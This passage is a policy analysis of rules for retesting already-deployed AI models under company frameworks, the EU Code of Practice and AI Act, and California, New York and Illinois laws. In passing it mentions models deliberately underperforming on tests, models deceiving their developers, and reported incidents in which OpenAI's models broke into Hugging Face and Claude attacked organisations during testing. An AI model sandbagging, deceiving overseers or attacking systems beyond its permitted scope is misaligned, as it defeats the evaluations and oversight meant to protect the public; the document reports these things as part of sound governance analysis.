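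Outsiders can easily check a fixed schedule only if the company publishes the date and result of each test. Microsoft promises to publish information about a model's capabilities, relevant evaluations and risk rating, but not to publish an update after every six-monthly screen. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether it is keeping to the schedule.

### Amazon, Meta and xAI

Amazon sets no regular interval for retesting models already in use, but it promises to test them again before major updates. If Amazon never updates a model, the rule never requires another test, however much elicitation improves. The rule is simple to follow, and it covers new weights that may be more dangerous than the old ones. But if a customer stays on an old version for two years, Amazon may not have tested that version since its release.

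The METR comparison lists Meta, but not xAI, among the companies with rules on when to test. METR's category includes rules about testing during training or before release, so being listed does not mean Meta has promised to retest finished models at regular intervals. The comparison also leaves xAI off its list of companies that aim to elicit a model's full capabilities. xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmark thresholds, and weak elicitation can leave a model's score below a threshold it could otherwise reach.

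## The European Union's Code of Practice

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to reassess a model when the case for accepting its risks has seriously weakened. The Code's examples of how this can happen include better evaluation methods and more inference compute, neither of which requires a change to the weights. Signatories must also update their model reports every six months, but only for their most capable models and with three exceptions.

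### Legal standing and signatories

The Code is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that these duties bind every frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the company has a waiver from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

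The main duties are in *Article 55* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. It requires companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods but gives no date for repeating the evaluations. Until the EU adopts a formal technical standard, a company may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission concentrates on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that does not sign has to show that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way, for example by comparing its measures with the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and access to its models. Signatories can withdraw at any time, though the Act would still bind them.

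The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and NAVER and G42 are not on the list. Most of the 21 do not make models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply to them. The experts who led the drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

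The Code goes further than some signatories' own policies. Amazon's policy, for example, sets no regular interval for retesting models already in use, but Amazon accepted the six-monthly rule by signing the Code.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now request information, evaluate models, require companies to reduce risks, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office and a company discuss the company's practices (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

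The AI Office can also test an old model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the Office has too little information to judge whether a company complies. It also allows tests to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If they noticed a scaffold that made an older model dangerous, their alert could lead the Office to test the model with that scaffold.

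The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including access to the weights, so the Office would not have to test through the public product. The Commission can also have the company switch off logging, which would keep the company from seeing how the Office tested the model. The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

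If such a test raises serious and well-supported concern, the European Commission can request stronger safeguards under Article 93. The article also allows it to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly. Better elicitation could cause such a change.

Enforcement has not started for the oldest models. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the rules become enforceable after one year for new models and after two years, in August 2027, for existing ones. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both came out before August 2025, so they appear to fall in the later group, where findings have had the most time to go out of date.

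### Lighter tests at trigger points

The safety chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures. Measure 1.2 requires "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at suitable trigger points throughout a model's life. A company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances. Affordances are what a model's surroundings allow it to do, for example because it has certain tools or little human oversight.

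This list covers, at least in part, three of the four kinds of trigger discussed at the start. Time corresponds to the calendar trigger, and training compute and development stage correspond to the compute trigger. Inference compute and affordances cover part of the elicitation trigger, since a new scaffold often gives a model more tools and longer runs. The fourth trigger, a new ability in a comparable model, is not on the list, although a company could add it.

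The list only gives examples, so a company might choose training compute as its sole trigger. But the tests have to continue "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the time after release, when a compute trigger is never reached. The company would struggle to reconcile its choice with the measure. The company must also describe and justify its trigger points in a framework document that it gives to the AI Office, so the Office has a chance to object.

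After a lighter test, or because of information from monitoring or serious incidents, the company may have to examine the model more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full assessment. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again. It must carry out a full assessment before it releases a model and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires an updated report.

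Lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation, so a company could repeat its automated test with the scaffold it used at release, get the same score and see no reason to test further. A trigger point is therefore most useful for an unchanged model if the company also commits to trying the best current elicitation methods at that point.

### The case for accepting a risk

Before releasing a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. This explanation usually depends on risk tiers, which resemble the capability thresholds in company policies. The tiers must be measurable, and the signatory must define at least one that the model has not reached.

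The wording of a tier affects how easily a finding can go out of date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, describes a hacking tier for models that can carry out damaging attacks for no more than human experts would cost. Under that description, a fall in token prices could move an unchanged model into the tier. As a practical test, METR suggests checking whether an "elicited" model can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. This test does not mention cost, so a company that used it alone would need to set a token budget and keep it up to date.

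Signatories must also include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. They have to justify the margin, but the Code sets no minimum size. It suggests considering how accurate similar past assessments were. A company that had retested several old models could set the margin for its next model using the gains it found, which would be better evidence than a forecast.

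In the same report, the company must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. Precise conditions make later decisions easier. For example, one condition might be "any public scaffold raises the model's score on our hacking test above 45%". If that happens, the company has a recognised ground for an update and does not need to debate whether the change is important enough. With a condition such as "a significant advance in elicitation", it would still need to have that debate.

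Outsiders may not know the conditions. The company sends the full report to the AI Office and has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A researcher who builds a better scaffold might therefore meet one of the conditions without realising it.

### What can undermine the case

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its argument has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

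- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People's use of the model, or its place in larger AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
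- Developments have made earlier evaluations much less informative about real use, have materially improved evaluation methods, or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

The list therefore includes both more inference compute and better evaluation methods, and either can change what is known about a model with fixed weights. The item on inference compute could apply when a company raises its own product's limits. It is less clear whether it also covers customers who buy more tokens because prices have fallen. But if the original test stopped at a budget that attackers can now easily exceed, the company would probably have to update its report under the last item anyway, because the test would no longer be a good guide to real use.

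The same item could apply when someone finds a flaw in a test or improves it, as METR did with the new tasks that lengthened GPT-5's estimated time horizon. However, an update is necessary only if the change materially weakens the company's argument. A new method that adds two points to the score of a model 30 points below the tier may not weaken it that much.

The Code's closest equivalent to a trigger based on comparable models is the one for incidents involving a similar model. If someone used a competitor's model in a serious cyberattack, a company might have to reconsider its own report on a model of similar ability. A comparable model passing a hard test is not an incident, so the company would need to argue from its monitoring or from the last item that its old finding had become doubtful.

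Measure 3.5 requires a company to monitor each model until it withdraws the model from the market, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. Suggested methods include setting up public leaderboards, monitoring software repositories and supporting outside research. The company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, which would let them test an older model with a new scaffold without it refusing the tasks. The company generally cannot hold back their results for more than 30 business days. It does not have to offer this access for a risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

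### The six-month rule and the deadlines

A signatory must give the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on a full assessment. Much as in OpenAI's policy, the signatory is exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified systemic risk.

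How the rule affects a model with unchanged weights depends on the exemption for models that have not changed. OpenAI's policy exempts models whose capabilities have not "materially" changed, but the Code's exemption omits that word and also mentions affordances. If customers can now connect the model to more tools, its affordances have changed and the exemption should not apply.

The Code does not settle whether a company can skip the six-monthly update when only the methods have improved. A company could argue that it can, because the Code lists better evaluation methods separately from changes in capability. On that reading, a better method reveals what the model could always do, and the model itself has not changed. The glossary supports a broader reading. It describes elicitation as work that helps to measure the full range of capabilities "that can likely be attained", and a new scaffold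 can extend that range. According to the Code's opening section, readers should also interpret its rules in light of their purpose, especially because AI develops so quickly, and the broader reading fits that purpose better.

Even under the narrow reading, a company must update the report if better methods materially undermine its argument, because the three exemptions apply only to the six-monthly date. The narrow reading mainly removes the scheduled check that could reveal the problem, so the argument's failure may go unnoticed if nobody has tried the new methods on the model.

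The deadline depends on what prompts the update. When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the assessment and the report before it offers the changed model to the public. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the approved update. The Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if the company acts in good faith and immediately supplies an interim report with its main reasons for accepting the risk.

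The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for testing most risks with most methods. To meet a six-month deadline, a company would therefore need to start testing by about the end of the fifth month, or earlier if it expected to need new tests or safeguards.

Companies must also review their whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model. They must assess whether their procedures are adequate and whether they have followed them. Companies can use this review to correct poorly chosen trigger points, but it does not require new tests of an old model.

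### An elicitation standard that rises

Appendix 3 sets the standard for evaluations in a full assessment. A company must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The Code's examples are adjusting inference compute, rate limits, scaffolds and tools; fine-tuning the model; and improving the prompts. The techniques must also reduce the risk that a model deliberately does badly on a test.

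The appendix adds two minimum requirements. The company must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the way under study, and it must match the conditions in which people are likely to use the model. Those conditions include scaffolds and tools already used with similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out similar use of its own model. So if a scaffold becomes popular with a competitor's model, the company may have to include it in its next full assessment even if its own customers have not yet adopted it.

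The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, so the standard rises over time. In the earlier notation, an assessment at time t must use methods close to the best in M(t). A test from a year earlier used methods from a smaller set, so it may no longer meet the standard even if it did then.

Hacking tests, for example, can quickly stop being state of the art. In 2025, a company that used the usual token budget could reasonably have called its test state of the art. By the summer of 2026, AISI had shown how much results improved with larger budgets, and the company would have had trouble defending the same budget in a new full assessment.

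The higher standard applies when a company carries out a full assessment, so it does not by itself make the old assessment a breach. In a full assessment, the company may reuse earlier work that is "still appropriate". It could reasonably reuse its analysis of harmful manipulation if only hacking methods have improved. It would be harder to justify reusing a low hacking score from a much weaker set-up, since Appendix 3 would not allow that set-up in a new test. The AI Office can check which set-up was used, because each Model Report has to describe how the company elicited the model's abilities.

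Matching likely attackers may require a large effort. The Code's security rules require companies to guard against outside thieves comparable to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The appendix on elicitation does not use this description, and the right comparison depends on the risk. But a group with those resources that had stolen a model's weights could easily pay for long runs and fine-tuning.

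### A new scaffold in the seventh month

Suppose a signatory releases a model at the start of January and leaves its weights unchanged. At release, the model scores 30% on the company's hacking test. The next risk tier begins at 60%, and the company's safety margin is 15 points, so the company accepts the risk only if the score is 45% or lower. At the start of August, an outside group publishes a new scaffold for hacking.

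The company first has to find out whether the scaffold matters. If the company has a trigger point for new tools or more inference compute, it should run a lighter test with the scaffold. Otherwise, it has to learn about the scaffold through monitoring. Published results on similar models could also give the company reasonable grounds to believe that its own report is out of date.

If the scaffold adds 8 points, as METR's best one did for GPT-4 on mostly software tasks, the score rises to 38% and the company's argument still holds. If it adds 20 points, the score rises to 50%, which is below the tier but above the 45% up to which the company said it would accept the risk, so its argument no longer holds. The company must then carry out a full assessment of the affected risks, update its report within a reasonable time and strengthen the safeguards if the risk is no longer acceptable. It may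 also have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

All of this applies whether or not the company has since released something stronger. The difference lies in the fixed date:

| Duty | Still among the company's most capable models | No longer among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter tests at the company's own trigger points | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring until the company withdraws the model | Yes | Yes |
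| Full assessment and update if the scaffold materially undermines the case | Yes | Yes |
| Updated report every six months | Yes, unless an exemption applies | No |
| Latest date for the next report if nobody notices the scaffold | January, if the company updated in July and no exemption applies | None |

For a model still among the most capable, the first six-month update was due at the start of July. If the company completed that update, the next is due in January, five months after the scaffold came out. The January assessment must use state-of-the-art elicitation, so it should include the scaffold or something as good.

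The company may instead have skipped the July update because nothing about the model had changed. If the scaffold then changes the model's capabilities in August, that reason no longer holds, and more than six months have passed since the last report. The Code does not specify whether the update is then due at once or by the next six-month date, in January. Since the tests alone take about four weeks, the company would do well to agree a date with the AI Office.

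The six-month update requirement may stop applying to many models early, because a company that releases a stronger model every few months can argue after each release that the previous one is no longer among its most capable. The Code does not define that group, though its use of the plural suggests that the group should include more than the single best model. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's flagship in the summer of 2026, and Astra followed in September. Depending on which models OpenAI counts as its most capable, the requirement could have stopped applying to Sol before its first six-month update was due.

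The company has less time if it adopts the scaffold in its own product. Putting a model into a new kind of agent, as OpenAI did with Astra and dots, can materially change how people use it. If the new product undermines the argument in the Model Report, the company must finish its assessment before offering the product to the public. An outside group's scaffold, by contrast, is already available to attackers when the company starts work.

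### Guidance and investigations in 2026

Guidance so far has dealt mostly with questions other than when to retest unchanged models. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, meant to help them apply the Code consistently. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that one meeting covered forecasts of when models might reach higher risk tiers and ways to identify harmful manipulation. Those forecasts could help a company decide when to test new models, but they do not measure how much more capable an old model might become with better methods.

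At the next meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how data on customers' use of a model can support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Such data can reveal abilities that a company's tests missed. It reveals less about skilled attackers, who may hide their activity or run a stolen copy. CADE mentions no advice on when a new elicitation method should lead to an updated report.

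The AI Office also needs people who follow new methods closely enough to ask companies about them. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who led its drafting warned that nobody there had the job of tracking frontier AI developments, because the few staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. They recommended a technical foresight unit and a large increase in staff. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing and evaluation. The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so a clearer rule on updates could come by July 2027.

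The first investigations under the new powers concern incidents during testing. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

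The Commission may not be able to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers incidents that happened while companies were testing their models. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

A serious incident is also one of the Code's grounds for updating a Model Report, and this ground can apply to similar models already on sale. The Commission could therefore ask whether either company reconsidered its reports on those models. According to Stanciuc, the requests were for more detail about the breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU.

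## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models. None requires developers to retest an unchanged model that is already on sale. But large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a retesting interval becomes enforceable if the developer includes one in its framework.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but SB 315's framework and audit duties start a year later. New York and Illinois reused much of California's wording, and the few differences affect how much influence the state has.

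### Which models the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The main duties apply to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Better elicitation cannot bring an old model within this definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations stays outside it even if a new scaffold makes the model dangerous. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed the limit so far, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws therefore cover few old models today and will cover more as current ones age. In the opening findings of its law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), California's legislature acknowledged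 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

A company that builds a new scaffold for another developer's model may have no duties under New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the law leaves out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

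The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm that a model causes together with other software counts if the model materially contributed, so an attack can still count if the model used a scaffold. But a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition might therefore not cover attacks by human hackers, even if an old model has become much better at assisting them.

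### Who decides what is "substantially modified"

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer does not have to publish another report on the model unless it releases a substantially modified version.

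SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough" to require a new report. In practice, the developer decides using a rule it writes itself. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, and the law gives them no guidance on when a model is substantially modified. The New York and Illinois laws use the same wording.

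A developer could write a broad rule that, for example, treats a new agent product as a substantial modification if the product raises the model's score on a dangerous-capability test by ten points. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to consider a new report when it put Astra into dots. Even that rule would probably not cover a scaffold from an outside group, because the developer would not be deploying a new version of anything.

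California has no simple way to tighten the definition of "substantially modified". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "substantially modified". Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covers, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The office could use those rules to define a substantial modification.

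### Duties that recur

A few duties do recur by the calendar, but they concern documents more than models.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the state office agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule; the state agency may have to agree |
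| Review of the framework | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Fixed date for retesting an unchanged model | None | None | None |

The three-monthly duty requires a developer to send a summary of "any assessment" of risk from its own use of its models. This duty looks most like a retesting schedule, but a developer that has made no new assessment seems to have nothing new to summarise. The duty also doesn't cover customers' use, and the state keeps the summaries confidential. The Illinois law is unclear because "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply either to the schedule or only to later updates.

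SB 53 requires a developer to review its framework every year and update it "as appropriate", which it could do properly without retesting any old models. If the developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "material modification". Dropping a retesting interval would surely qualify, but the law sets no standard for the justification. Microsoft said it ended its deeper six-monthly assessments to align with industry standards, and that reason might be enough.

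Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A worrying retest result does not count as an incident, because the definitions require actual harm or, where a model deceives its developer, deception outside a test designed to produce it. A company that finds its two-year-old model can help build a biological weapon therefore has no duty to report this as an incident, and its framework determines what it must do next.

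Employees could still reveal the problem. California and Illinois protect staff who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, and require large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's RAISE Act has no such section.

### Intervals that companies write for themselves

A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty in all three states. The California provision, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Kodama and Chen therefore describe the commitments in these frameworks as legally binding. If a framework promises to test every model on sale every six months, skipping a test is a violation, even though the state laws don't set that interval.

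How easily an investigator can prove that a company broke its promise depends heavily on the wording. They can check a promise to test "every six months" against a test log. To show that OpenAI had broken its promise to reassess its evaluations "as needed", they would have to prove that a reassessment was needed. Google says only that it "may" run some tests more often, so it could keep that promise without ever doing so.

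Because a company could be fined for missing retest dates in its own framework, a cautious lawyer has a reason to leave them out. Suppose a company promises to retest ten old models every six months and misses every date for a year. If each of the 20 missed tests is a separate violation, which the laws do not settle, the company could owe at most $20 million in California and $58 million in New York or Illinois. A competitor that promised no retests would owe nothing, even if its findings were older. When Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, it only had to admit this publicly. If a framework under SB 53 had contained the same deadline, the delay could have been a violation, though probably not a severe one.

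The threat of penalties is easy to overstate. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a researcher who notices a missed test cannot sue the company over it.

There is also little sign so far that SB 53 has led companies to stop testing at fixed intervals. Anthropic and Microsoft dropped their fixed testing schedules a month after the law took effect, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had dropped theirs before California passed it. Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's six-monthly decision both came after the law took effect, so they were still willing to commit to dates for reports and decisions, which are easier to keep than dates for tests.

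A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes for the state. An interval for repeating evaluations that appears only in the voluntary policy would not be enforceable in the same way. The company still could not legally lie about following it, because all three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

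New York's law requires somewhat more than California's. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of ten topics, whereas California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. None of the topics covers retesting models already in use. The closest is the review of assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", which happens before release. The topic on using national and international standards and agreed best practice could become more relevant if a standards body recommended a retesting interval, because developers would have to explain how they took account of such standards.

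### What an Illinois auditor could find

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm ZwillGen, California's SB 53 omitted the annual audits proposed in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the Illinois law's main addition to the other states' rules.

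Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. This wording supports Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which calls the audit a "compliance audit". Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* instead refers to "safety audits of frontier AI models", which suggests that the auditor examines the models.

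An auditor could therefore easily criticise a company for missing a test its framework required. If the framework has no such requirement, the auditor cannot call an old finding a violation just because better methods now exist. But the same section also bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor a second, narrower way to question the finding.

Suppose a developer writes in 2028 that its model cannot carry out a network attack without human help. In 2029, an outside group publishes a scaffold that enables the model to do so. If the developer knows this and repeats the claim in a new document, the auditor could report a breach. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer that had never tried the scaffold might rely on that exception, and the dispute would then be about whether it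 was reasonable not to try it. It is also unclear whether leaving the 2028 document online counts as repeating the claim.

The developer could avoid the problem by writing that the model failed all ten attempts in January 2028, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. That sentence will stay true whatever anyone invents later. Readers can also see from it how old the test is and what it left out.

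The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. That assessment could mention that nobody at the company tracks new elicitation methods, even if the framework does not require anyone to. The law gives the auditor access to all "materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but does not mention running the model. An auditor who doubted an old score could read the records behind it but might not be able to repeat the test.

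Auditors will also depend on the companies they audit for work. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes AI evaluation as a new profession whose members audit systems for the companies that make them. Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer, as well as payments that depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

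The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders might then learn for the first time whether a company keeps to a schedule such as Microsoft's six-monthly screen, if the schedule is in a framework the law covers.

### The argument over disclosure without a fixed interval

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of California's approach. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use when they write later laws.

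Research on elicitation gives this argument some support. Better elicitation methods added 8 points to one model's score and 62 to another's on different tasks, so a legislature would have had little basis for choosing six months over three or twelve. Anthropic also found that a three-month deadline led to rushed tests. A strict rule might not have passed anyway. Before the governor signed SB 53, Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* reported that analysts thought the bill had a better chance because it relied on disclosure instead of detailed engineering rules. Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice also already face a six-month rule for their most capable models.

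Disclosure produces evidence only when a developer has something to disclose, which weakens the argument. For an unchanged model, the public may see one report at release and nothing afterwards, and so cannot tell whether the company has retested it. New York's legislature had considered a stronger duty, which the amended Act omits. The original bill, described in Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), barred developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court might have applied this ban to a model still on sale after a new scaffold had made it dangerous.

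Singer and colleagues do not treat SB 53 as sufficient either. They recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also want a robust system for verifying companies' claims. Their study may have some influence on the people who apply the law, because one of its writers has since joined the state office that receives the internal-use summaries, while another has joined Anthropic.

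More evaluators would help with old models only if someone asked them to test those models. A state could encourage retesting without setting how often it must happen, by requiring developers to publish the date, token budget and elicitation methods of the latest test for each model on sale. New York's office could consider such a rule under its power to add reporting and publication requirements.
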